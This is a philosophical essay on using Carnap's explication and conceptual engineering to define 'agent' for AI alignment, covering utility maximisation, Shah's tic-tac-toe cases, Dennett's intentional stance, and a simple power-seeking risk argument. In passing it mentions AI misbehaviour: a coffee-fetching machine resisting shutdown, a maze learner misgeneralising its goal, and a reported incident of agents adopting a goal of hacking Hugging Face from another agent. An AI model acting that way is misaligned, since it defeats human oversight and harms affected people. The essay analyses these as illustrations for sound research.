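# Carnapian Explication and Conceptual Engineering as Ways to Define Agency

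## Two ways to define an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Many arguments in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, are about agents and how they would behave, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. One candidate, from economics and decision theory, is that an agent is whatever maximises a utility function, meaning whatever acts to get the outcomes that score highest on some scale of preference.

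One way to judge that definition is intuition-matching, which means checking whether it classifies real and imagined cases as people intuitively would. By this standard, the definition is wrong if it counts a rock on a hillside as an agent. Its defender then adds a clause to exclude rocks, and critics look for another counterexample. Explication, a method of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and a form of what philosophers now call conceptual engineering, replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. Someone who explicates "agent" therefore asks first what the definition is for, and treats the rock as a problem only if counting it as an agent interferes with that purpose.

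### The terms in the definition

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a program that plays tic-tac-toe, it is the full list of board positions with, for each one, the chance that the program marks each free square. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome to represent how much something prefers it: 1 for a win, say, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A policy π maximises the function U if no other policy has a higher expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome o times its probability under the policy, summed over all outcomes:

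$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Suppose one policy wins 70 per cent of its games and loses the rest, while another wins half and draws half. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, their expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.75, so the second policy is better. If a draw is worth only 0.2, the second policy's expected utility falls to 0.6, and the first is better. We can't tell whether a policy maximises expected utility without specifying the utility function, and the short definition doesn't specify one.

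Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) starts the scale with a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, and moves up to a chess engine, which pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimizer" in a narrower sense, for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The paper's contrasting example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Being an optimizer in this sense depends on a system's internal workings, unlike maximising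 a utility function, which depends only on its behaviour.

### The method of cases

The extension of a concept is the set of things that fall under it. On the classical theory of concepts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) traces through much of the history of philosophy, a definition fixes the extension by giving necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, a bachelor must be unmarried and must be a man, so each condition is necessary, and anyone who meets both is a bachelor, so together they are sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* adds that the conditions must hold across all possible worlds, so an imagined counterexample can refute a definition just as a real one can.

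A critic can show that a definition is too wide by describing something that meets its conditions but falls outside the concept, or too narrow by describing something that falls under the concept without meeting the conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases*). The evidence in both cases is an intuition, a state of mind in which some proposition simply seems true. Philosophers call this way of testing definitions the method of cases. A familiar example comes from Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Dozens of papers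 later, philosophers still don't agree on a definition of knowledge.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the method relies on intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) treats a clash with intuition as evidence against a theory, which other considerations can outweigh. Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, denies that the method relies on intuitions, because a judgement about Smith is the same sort of judgement that a reader makes about a character in a novel or a person in the news. The dispute changes little for definitions of agency, since on either account the definition has to fit a verdict already reached about the case.

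The alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2018) applied a test of this kind to goal-directedness in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. Shah compared two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and computes the best move by looking ahead through the possible replies. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, so they maximise the same utility function equally well, yet only the first seems to be trying to win. Shah attributed this difference to what would happen if someone reversed the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program would still play perfectly, while the second would lose to almost anyone.

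The natural repair is to call a system goal-directed when its behaviour in new circumstances is predictable from some goal. But "follow this particular policy" must not count as a goal, or the table would have one too, and "pick actions that begin with the letter A" must not count either. Shah wanted to exclude both but had no theory that did so. A commenter under the post proposed excluding the second by requiring that the standard a system uses to rank actions not depend on how they are named or encoded. Participants in the discussion also struggled to classify a system whose goal is to do whatever some person approves of. Excluding it seemed arbitrary and likely to require more exceptions, and a later reply dropped the exclusion but maintained that the difference still mattered. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers another repair, in answer to the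 complaint that every object maximises some utility function. Its test is whether modelling a thing as a maximiser is a good idea, not just whether an observer can do it.

The tic-tac-toe case was useful because it showed that when people call something goal-directed, they care about how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions. A definition that ignored this would be a poor one for most purposes. But intuition-matching gives no way to tell which cases justify changing the definition. The table and the letter A both count against it because both feel wrong, even though the quibble about the alphabet hardly matters and failing to foresee what a system does under new rules could be disastrous.

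### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the viewpoint of an observer who has to predict a system. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for doing this. From the physical stance, the observer predicts a thing from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Predicting what the same clock will do after someone has pumped it full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

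Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. A chess player takes this stance when they expect the computer to leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook by capturing it. The player doesn't need to know anything about the circuits or the program. These predictions depend on the thing being more or less rational, whereas predictions from the design stance depend on it working properly, and they get worse the less rational it is.

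Dennett went further and defined having beliefs entirely by predictive success. For him, a true believer is any system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Thermostats and clams therefore have beliefs, in a modest sense. On this view, whether the strategy works on a given system is an objective matter, although only someone who adopts the strategy can see the pattern. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for alignment researchers, concludes that people should stop arguing over whether a system will "be an agent" and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what they know about it.

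That is good advice for someone who can run the system and score the predictions, but it is less helpful to someone worried about a catastrophe. A record of good predictions covers only situations that have already come up, and the catastrophic ones have not. Some further fact about the system's mechanism, or about how training shaped it, has to explain why the predictions would still hold in catastrophic situations.

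### What alignment researchers want a definition for

One use of a definition of agency is in arguments that some class of AI systems is dangerous because its members are agents or pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives a short version, in which AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at attaining them, so people face a serious risk to the extent that the systems' goals may differ from theirs. Applying this to future systems requires "goal-directed" to mean the same thing in two claims, that advanced AI will be goal-directed and that goal-directed AI is dangerous. A loose definition makes the first claim easy to support but the second doubtful, and a strict one tends to do the reverse. These arguments also depend on predictions about how systems will behave in new situations. Shah gave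 the standard example of a machine that stops people from switching it off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. If no one has ever tried to switch the machine off, a definition that merely fits its past behaviour does not support the prediction that it will resist.

Other researchers want to detect goals in systems that already exist. They can't always do this from a system's performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or for red things, and its performance in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two goals would lead it to different places. Levine asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them and what they are, and points to an incident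 of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent rather than a human, so an investigator who assumed that a program's goals are simply its operator's would have misidentified it.

Rules and standards for AI agents also need a definition, at least to settle what they apply to. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as systems in which large language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that files someone's expense claims every month arguably meets the first description but cannot meet the second. Lassiter and Bent complain that researchers end up testing very different systems under one name,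 so their results can't be compared.

Regulators have proposed definitions of an agent, and academics continue to do so. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent as a system that can pursue goals in several domains, through increasingly complex and consequential actions, with little outside control. That may be adequate for describing an experiment, but an official who had to enforce it would want to know how complex the actions must be and how much outside control is allowed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead gives a classical definition with five required elements: standing intent, situated perception, appraisal of what is significant, constrained selection among actions, and feedback with revision. A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is.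 But an element may be only partly present, so the line between agents and other systems is less sharp than it looks.

### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, had a more basic reason for wanting better concepts. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim of its research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. A ten-year-old, or a first-rate mathematician in 1700, could get confused about how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity and what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides. An ordinary twenty-year-old student today does better, without being more talented, because Georg Cantor and other mathematicians developed more coherent concepts and passed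 them on.

Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo seem unlikely to try to take over the world, partly because they reason only about a board. Some of the hard problems of alignment seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say what that means. It cannot require a correct account of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world well without one. Soares argued that until someone can distinguish reasoning about the real world from reasoning only about a board, researchers cannot state the problem precisely, let alone direct a powerful optimizer at a chosen task.

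Deconfusion describes a result but not how to reach it. It is also hard for outsiders to verify. Soares granted that, for the time being, people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with few concrete demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

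## Carnap's method for replacing a vague concept

Carnap described a procedure for replacing unclear concepts with better ones nearly seventy years before MIRI called its aim deconfusion. While working on a theory of probability, he found that scientists used words such as "probable" and "confirms" without defining them exactly. He set out the procedure in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and De Benedetto (2023) notes that the rest of the book is an extended example of it. Carnap called the inexact concept the explicandum and its more exact replacement the explicatum.

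### The two steps

Someone who explicates a concept begins by clarifying the explicandum. Carnap complained that philosophers start answering questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is life?" before they have checked that the word is clear enough to investigate. He recommended clarifying the word informally, by giving some examples of the intended use and some of uses to set aside. These examples specify the problem but do not yet define the word. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) reports two of Carnap's illustrations. Someone explicating "salt" might say that they mean the word as people use it in the household, not in its wider chemical sense, and someone explicating "true" might say that they mean the word as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend".

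Skipping this step can cause problems. The logician Alfred Tarski gave a formal account of what it means for a conclusion to follow logically from premises. In 1990 John Etchemendy objected that Tarski's account failed to capture the intuitive notion, but he did not make clear what that notion was. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, think that this omission slowed the debate that followed.

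The next step is to state explicit rules for using the explicatum, in the vocabulary of the theory it will belong to. For household salt, Carnap's explicatum was sodium chloride, or NaCl, a concept from chemistry. For "true", it was Tarski's definition of truth for sentences. The rules often take the form of a definition, but they don't have to. The philosopher Carl Hempel, for example, explicated scientific explanation without fully defining it. The theory doesn't have to use logical symbols either. Carnap thought a specially constructed formal language was the most efficient tool, but "advisable only in special cases" for philosophical explications.

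### The four criteria

Carnap judged an explicatum by its similarity to the explicandum, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. All four are matters of degree.

To be similar enough, the explicatum must be usable "in most cases in which the explicandum has so far been used". Carnap added that "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted". Some difference is unavoidable, because an exact concept can't coincide completely with a vague one. Carnap also rejected the weaker requirement that the explicatum be as close to the explicandum as the vagueness allows, arguing that scientists often depart further from the old concept and have good reasons to do so.

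Exactness requires rules of use "in an exact form" that bring the explicatum into "a well-connected system of scientific concepts". The connections matter as well as the precision. People could count before Gottlob Frege defined the numbers, and the word "two" was not vague. Frege's achievement was to define it in terms of logic, so that mathematicians could see how arithmetic and logic were related.

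A fruitful concept is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". For an empirical concept these are laws of nature, and for a logical concept they are theorems. Carnap also wanted the explicatum to be "as simple as possible", which he measured by the form of its definition and of the laws that contain it. Simplicity is the least important of the four requirements, and is used to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the others.

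### Fish and temperature

People once used "fish" for more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* points out that the Oxford English Dictionary still gives "any animal living exclusively in the water" as a popular sense of the word. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* to distinguish the two. A piscis is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. This definition clearly excludes whales, even though they were clear cases of fish in the old sense.

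The zoologists' concept *piscis* excludes whales, which would refute it if definitions had to match intuition. Carnap asked why zoologists hadn't instead chosen *piscis\**, an equally exact concept that includes whales and seals. He answered that animals that live in water have little else in common, whereas animals with the features of a *piscis* share many other properties. For example, a general statement about how *piscis\** breathe or feed their young would need an exception for whales. Zoologists gave up some similarity to the everyday concept of fish because *piscis* supports more general statements.

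Österblom doubts that piscis\* could have been as exact as Carnap supposed, since "lives in water" doesn't settle how to classify animals that spend only part of their time there. Carnap's definition of piscis is also out of date, because biologists now exclude mammals mainly by ancestry. This doesn't count against the method, since later scientists can treat an earlier explicatum as a new explicandum.

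Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, uses this example to explain why an explication is not just a definition. A definition has two parts, the expression being defined and the words that define it, while an explication has three: the old concept, the new concept and the rules for using the new one. "A piscis is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" stipulates what a new word means, so no fact about whales can make it false. But the decision to replace "fish" with "piscis" can still be a mistake, depending on the purpose. It was a good decision for zoology, but a fishmonger has no reason to make it.

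Carnap's second example replaces "warm" in two stages, first with "warmer" and then with temperature. "Warm" is a classificatory concept, which sorts things into kinds. "Warmer" is comparative and puts things in order, and temperature is quantitative and assigns them numbers. Carnap considered quantitative concepts the most powerful, because they allow more precise descriptions and more comprehensive laws. To count temperature as similar enough to "warmer", he required only that, in most cases, the thing that feels warmer has the higher temperature.

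A precise concept can be a good replacement for a vague one even if the two disagree in some cases. Suppose someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same temperature. People conclude that they were wrong about the room, not that temperature is a bad replacement for "warmer". This means that "warmer" itself has come to mean "having a higher temperature". Similarly, nobody counts it against the thermometer when it shows a difference of 0.1 °C between two rooms that feel identical.

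Temperature has this authority because it appears in many important laws. Defining a quantity exactly doesn't guarantee that it will. Carnap mentioned that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, then discarded the concept when they found no laws connecting the scores with anything else.

### Two concepts of confirmation

Clarifying the explicandum sometimes reveals that one word has been standing for two concepts. Carnap's main example was "confirms", as when a scientist says that an experiment confirms a hypothesis. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) its probability given that evidence. Then "E confirms H" could mean either of two things:

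$$\text{absolute confirmation:}\quad P(H \mid E) > r$$

$$\text{incremental confirmation:}\quad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

Here r is a fixed threshold of at least one half. Absolute confirmation means that H is probable given the evidence, and incremental confirmation means that the evidence raises the probability of H.

Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, uses a fair coin to show that incremental and absolute confirmation can disagree. Before two tosses, the probability that both will land heads is 1/4. If the first lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2. This evidence incrementally confirms the hypothesis but does not absolutely confirm it, because absolute confirmation requires a probability above a threshold of at least 1/2. The reverse can happen with three tosses. The probability of at least one head is 7/8 at the start and falls to 3/4 if the first toss lands tails. If the threshold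 is 1/2, that toss absolutely confirms that there will be at least one head, even though it makes this less likely.

Hempel conflated incremental and absolute confirmation in an influential 1945 study. He held that a single thing that is both F and G confirms the generalisation that all Fs are G. This is plausible only for incremental confirmation, because one observation can't usually make a generalisation probable. But he also held that evidence that confirms a hypothesis confirms everything that follows logically from it. This is true of absolute confirmation, because whatever follows from a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis itself, but it is not true of incremental confirmation. When the first of two fair coin tosses lands heads, "both tosses land heads" becomes more probable, but "the second toss lands heads", which follows from it, still has a probability of 1/2.

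Anyone who combines the two ideas can therefore make evidence confirm a statement it has no bearing on. They join the irrelevant statement to one that the evidence supports, note that the evidence raises the probability of the conjunction, and then infer that it also confirms the irrelevant statement, which follows from the conjunction. Hempel had noticed that individually plausible principles like these could together imply that every statement confirms every other. In a passage quoted by Huber (2012), Carnap suggested that Hempel had inadvertently shifted from one explicandum to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap admitted in the preface to the second edition of his book (1962) that parts of the first edition had also failed to keep the two concepts separate.

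Both explicata do well by Carnap's criteria. They are more exact than the ordinary word, and, with the axioms of probability and some further mathematical assumptions, they yield many familiar patterns of scientific inference. They connect confirmation to statistics and economics, which already used probability theory, and they are hardly more complicated than conditional probability. Yet neither matches what people ordinarily mean by "confirm". Maher points out that any evidence absolutely confirms that triangles have three sides, since that is already certain, but nobody would say that rain confirms it. And one toss landing heads incrementally confirms that a fair coin will land heads a thousand times in a row, but nobody would call that hypothesis confirmed. A philosopher who insisted on matching ordinary judgments would have to reject both concepts and the explanation they provide of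 where Hempel's principles went wrong.

The letter P in these formulas is also ambiguous. Suppose a coin has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides, and nobody knows which. One can say that the probability of heads is 1/2, or that it is either 0 or 1 but unknown. Carnap distinguished these two senses of probability, the degree to which evidence supports a statement and the long-run frequency of an outcome. P must have the first sense here, because a scientific theory is either true or false and has no long-run frequency of being true.

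### Brun's revisions

Carnap's official criteria don't entirely fit his own examples. In a 1963 reply to critics, he described the method more loosely, and Brun uses that reply to guide a revised account.

His first change is to the similarity requirement. Brun argues that the old and new concepts need not apply to any of the same things, though "most cases" may suggest that they must largely overlap. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann each identified the number two with a set. Zermelo's was {{∅}}, whose only member is the set containing the empty set, and von Neumann's was {∅, {∅}}, which has two members. People who said "two" can't have been referring to both sets, but either set will do for arithmetic. On Brun's reading, an explicatum is similar enough if it can serve the explicandum's purpose in the contexts that matter. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature serves the purpose of "it will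 be very hot tomorrow" better than that sentence does. The botanist's concept of a berry, which includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries, doesn't serve the cook's purpose, so the philosopher P. F. Strawson's complaint that explication merely changes the subject would be fair if it replaced the cook's concept.

Brun also treats consistency and freedom from ambiguity as strict requirements. Carnap's four criteria come in degrees, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, but a concept whose rules lead to a contradiction is inadequate however fruitful it is.

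Brun disagrees with what Carnap wrote about vagueness. Carnap said in 1963 that greater precision was "the only essential requirement", and most interpreters have read him literally. Brun requires only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum. He argues that zoologists preferred piscis because of which animals it grouped together, and that it would have been worth adopting even if it were just as vague as fish. Piscis is probably less vague, if Österblom is right about animals that live only partly in water, but Brun's argument requires only that zoologists would have wanted it anyway, which seems correct.

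Finally, Brun adds other virtues that a concept may need, depending on the theory's purpose. It may have to be easy to measure, apply widely, or help people explain things, predict new phenomena or settle practical questions. He therefore tells anyone explicating a concept to write down the purpose and the conditions of success before proposing an explicatum, and then to check the explicatum against both.

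Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which geologists use to identify specimens, shows how this works. The explicandum is "harder than", said of minerals and understood as resistance to scratching, not to bending or breaking. Brun's conditions of similarity are that diamond should count as harder than most other minerals and talc as not hard at all, and that the relation should put minerals in a consistent order. The practical conditions are that the test should cover all minerals and be easy to carry out, even if this makes it less precise. The explicatum is that x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. Some minerals resist scratching more on one face than on another, but Brun thinks the test's wide scope and convenience outweigh this flaw. The scale also doesn't measure how much harder one mineral is than another, but someone identifying a stone may not need to know that.

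### The pull between similarity and fruitfulness

Dutilh Novaes and Reck find a deeper difficulty in Carnap's criteria, a tension between similarity and fruitfulness. An explicatum has to match the explicandum closely enough to be a replacement for that concept in particular, but it also has to reveal something that the explicandum could not, or there would be no point in replacing it. They compare this with the paradox of analysis, an old puzzle about defining concepts. It seems that an analysis can't be both correct and informative, because a correct one must give back the concept it started from, and one that tells us something new must have changed that concept. Carnap avoided the problem by denying that the explicatum and explicandum have to be identical.

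Their example from the history of logic shows what a mismatch can leave out. Debaters in Plato's Academy used many kinds of argument, including analogies and arguments from examples. Aristotle defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which excluded analogies and arguments from examples. His formal system was narrower still, covering only two-premise arguments made up of sentences of the form "All A are B", "No A is B", "Some A is B" and "Some A is not B". Each step made logic more exact but excluded arguments that people continued to use.

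Dutilh Novaes and Reck maintain that this is a paradox and not just a trade-off. That seems too strong if similarity means what Brun takes it to mean. A new concept can do an old concept's job and also do things that the old one could not, as temperature does. Their example of the Goldberg Rule, which they offer as an analogy and not as an explication, also suggests this. The rule is a simple formula that predicts from a patient's personality test results whether the patient is neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 55 to 67 per cent for expert judgement. Such formulas ignore much of what an expert would consider relevant, so they bear little resemblance to expert judgement, but they answer the same question. The remaining conflict lies in choosing which of the old concept's jobs to preserve. Aristotle's system, for example, can't replace the debaters' notion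 of an argument for someone who wants to assess analogies.

They also conclude that exactness is valuable mainly because it makes concepts more fruitful. Österblom rejects this as a reading of Carnap, who repeatedly described explication as the search for a more exact concept. The conclusion is easier to accept as advice, given what Carnap said about the psychologists' exact but useless quantities.

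None of these arguments identifies a single correct explicatum, and Carnap thought that looking for one was a mistake. "What is the product of 3 and 5?" is an exact question, so an answer can be exactly right or wrong, but explication starts from an inexact concept, which doesn't settle every detail of its replacement. He concluded that we should instead ask whether a proposed explicatum is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another. People with different purposes may reasonably answer differently. Even people with the same purpose may disagree because, as Brun concedes, there is no exact rule for how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness. Some answers are still better than others. Piscis was a better concept for zoology than piscis\*, and an inconsistent concept would have been worse than either.

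In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it lost its status as a planet. Astronomers can find out by observation whether Pluto has cleared its neighbourhood, but not whether clearing it is part of what a planet really is. Planetary scientists who oppose the definition therefore have to show that a different one would be more useful to their science.

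## Does replacing a concept change the subject?

Suppose someone asks whether a language model is an agent, and a researcher answers by giving a new definition of "agent" and showing that the model meets it. The person who asked may feel that the researcher has answered a different question. P. F. Strawson made this complaint about explication in a 1963 essay for a volume on Carnap's work. He thought that giving scientific definitions to someone puzzled by an everyday concept changes the subject, much like giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

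### Warm plates and pocketknives

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) reconstructs the more careful argument behind Strawson's famous remark about the heart. For Strawson, a philosophical problem typically arises when thinking about a concept leads people to a conclusion they can't accept. Solving the problem means finding the mistake and explaining why it didn't look like one.

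Pinder illustrates this with Carnap's own example. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems that the plate can't really be either. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "high temperature" and "low temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that one of them is mistaken. But it doesn't follow that one of them was mistaken about whether the plate was warm, since "warm" may partly describe how a thing feels. We also haven't learned why the original argument seemed sound. The concept of temperature serves a narrower purpose than "warm", so we can't use it to state the old puzzle.

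Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist cuts very thin slices with a microtome, and nobody accuses them of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher answered, in a passage that Pinder quotes, that nobody does so because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. A microtome doesn't help someone who wants to learn to use a pocketknife.

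Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems result from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his reply, a problem that disappears in a more precise language was never genuine. This reply is not enough for the warm plate, because Strawson wanted to know how the confusion arose. The reply works better for confirmation. By separating absolute from incremental confirmation, Carnap showed that Hempel's principles could not be combined and why each had looked right, which is everything Strawson asked for. But he did this by clarifying the old word, before anyone replaced it. The plate may have a similar solution. If "warm" has an objective sense and a subjective one, then Jessica or Luke is wrong in the objective sense, while in the subjective sense the plate can be warm to one and cold to the other.

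Explication can also clarify an old concept if people keep using it alongside the new one. For example, Maher used a precise concept of confirmation to prove that finding something that is both F and G need not confirm that all Fs are G, even without background evidence. He then translated the proof back into ordinary terms and argued that the same holds for the ordinary concept. Pinder points out that Strawson's objection doesn't apply, because Maher hasn't given up the old concept. Still, Maher's inference depends on how well the two concepts match, and checking this requires the close study of ordinary usage that Strawson recommended.

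Brun considers the objection harmless when it shows only that a new concept is unsuitable in some context, as the botanist's "berry" is in a kitchen. It becomes serious when someone wants to understand the old concept itself. The astronomers who redefined "planet" wanted a principled way to classify objects in the solar system, and they weren't puzzled by the everyday idea of a planet. Pinder shows that one topic can give rise to both kinds of project. For example, it is hard to say how I know that I am sitting in an armchair if I could be vividly dreaming it. A philosopher who replaces "knowledge" with "true belief formed by a reliable process" can say that I have this new kind of knowledge as long as my senses are in fact reliable. That doesn't explain why the dream argument is so persuasive, but the new concept might still be useful for classifying states of mind.

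Most alignment researchers are in the bacteriologist's position. They want to know what AI systems will do, so they lose nothing if the concept that best predicts this differs from the everyday concept of an agent. But someone who asks whether an AI system could deserve blame for its actions, as a human agent can, is asking about the everyday concept. Measuring how well goals predict the system's behaviour would not answer their question.

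### From explication to conceptual engineering

Philosophers have since applied Carnap's idea far outside science. David Chalmers's *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020) defines conceptual engineering as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. It distinguishes re-engineering, which repairs or replaces an old concept, from de novo engineering, which builds a new one. Explication is a kind of re-engineering. Supervenience, a relation that philosophers worked out during the twentieth century, is an example of de novo engineering. A painting's beauty supervenes on its colours and shapes if any painting with exactly the same colours and shapes would be equally beautiful.

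Strawson's objection applies less to a new concept, because nobody was already using it to ask questions. In alignment, Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" for a learned model that is itself an optimizer, and no one could object that the word already meant something else. Redefining "agent" is riskier. Chalmers defends keeping an old word in some cases, because familiar words play an important role in explanations and a new definition can take over that role. But readers may still rely on the word's old associations after its definition has changed.

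Sally Haslanger's work on gender and race shows how far a redesigned concept can depart from intuition. In a 2000 paper, she asked what gender and race are and also what we want them to be. She defined "woman" partly in terms of oppression, so that the concept would help people identify and oppose injustice. Under this definition, a woman whom nobody oppressed would not count as a woman. Someone trying to match intuitions would see this as a decisive counterexample, but Haslanger was asking whether the concept served its political purpose. She recognized that she might be answering "questions that weren't being asked". Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, traces that phrase back to Strawson's worry.

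How to judge a redesigned concept depends on what was wrong with the old one. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, gives the example of death. Doctors need to know when they may stop treatment, and artificial respiration and organ transplants have made the old concept too imprecise for that decision. A new concept succeeds if doctors can use it to decide. If a concept leads to paradoxes, its replacement should resolve them, and if a slur encourages people to mistreat others, reformers succeed when they interrupt that pattern. On this view, Strawson and Carnap disagreed partly because they wanted different things from a concept.

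Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped much of the recent debate, describes conceptual engineering as improving defective ways of representing the world. Chalmers finds this too narrow, since it would be odd to define bridge engineering as the repair of bridges. According to *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder, 2023), Cappelen thinks such a repair changes a word's intension, meaning what the word would apply to in each possible situation. If a philosopher persuaded everyone to count state-sponsored cyberattacks as acts of war, the intension of "war" would change. Cappelen holds that people could still be discussing the same topic, provided that the revision stayed within certain limits. He has no full account of what a topic is or where the limits lie, and he doubts that anyone can control such changes.

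### Same function or same subject matter?

Philosophers have offered several accounts of when a revised concept is still about the same thing. Some look for continuity of function, so that a new concept of marriage is still about marriage if it does the job of the old one. Others look for continuity of subject matter, which doesn't depend on the concept's job. Sarah Sawyer holds that people were talking about fish both before and after they stopped counting whales as fish, so the change can count as a discovery about fish and not just a change in how people speak.

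Belleri argues that neither approach can defeat a determined critic. If we describe the function of "marriage" broadly, as classifying unions in which consenting adults take on certain commitments to each other, its function stayed the same when people began to include same-sex couples. If we describe it narrowly, as classifying such unions within a patriarchal society that recognised only heterosexual ones, its function changed. Sameness of subject matter can also be judged loosely or strictly. Two people who say "the leaves are green", one meaning olive-green and the other laurel-green, are talking about the same thing loosely but not strictly. Belleri thinks that both descriptions are legitimate, so the critic can always choose the strict one and the engineer the loose one. She concludes that critics should specify which they mean, and that engineers should still prepare for practical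 problems such as misunderstandings and merely verbal disputes.

Belleri is probably right that nothing settles the matter in general, but the purpose of a particular inquiry often shows how narrowly to describe a function. "Helping people predict what a system will do" is a broad description of the function of "agent", and many definitions preserve it. "Helping people predict what a system will do in situations that no one has observed" is narrower, and arguments about catastrophe depend on it. Continuity of subject matter is less helpful here because it assumes that "agent" already picks out a single kind of thing, which researchers dispute.

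### A test for risk arguments

A very simple risk argument has two premises:

1. Advanced AI systems will be agents.
2. Agents seek power.

The conclusion is that advanced AI systems will seek power, meaning that they will try to gain resources and influence. This follows if "agent" means the same thing in both premises. If it doesn't, the argument has this form, where A stands for advanced AI systems, G₁ and G₂ for the two senses of "agent", and P for things that seek power:

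$$\text{Every } A \text{ is } G_1. \quad \text{Every } G_2 \text{ is } P. \quad \text{So every } A \text{ is } P.$$

That argument is invalid. Repairing it requires the added premise that advanced AI systems that are agents in the first sense are also agents in the second. This may be the hardest part of the argument to defend, and using one word for both senses makes that premise easy to miss.

A common argument for the first premise is that, whatever a system cares about, it will do best by assigning consistent numerical values to those things and maximising the expected total. Even if this shows that advanced AI systems will maximise some utility function, the same is true of anything, because one can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to everything else. A rock that lies still maximises such a function. So if an agent is anything that maximises some utility function,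 the first premise is true but the second is false, since rocks don't seek power.

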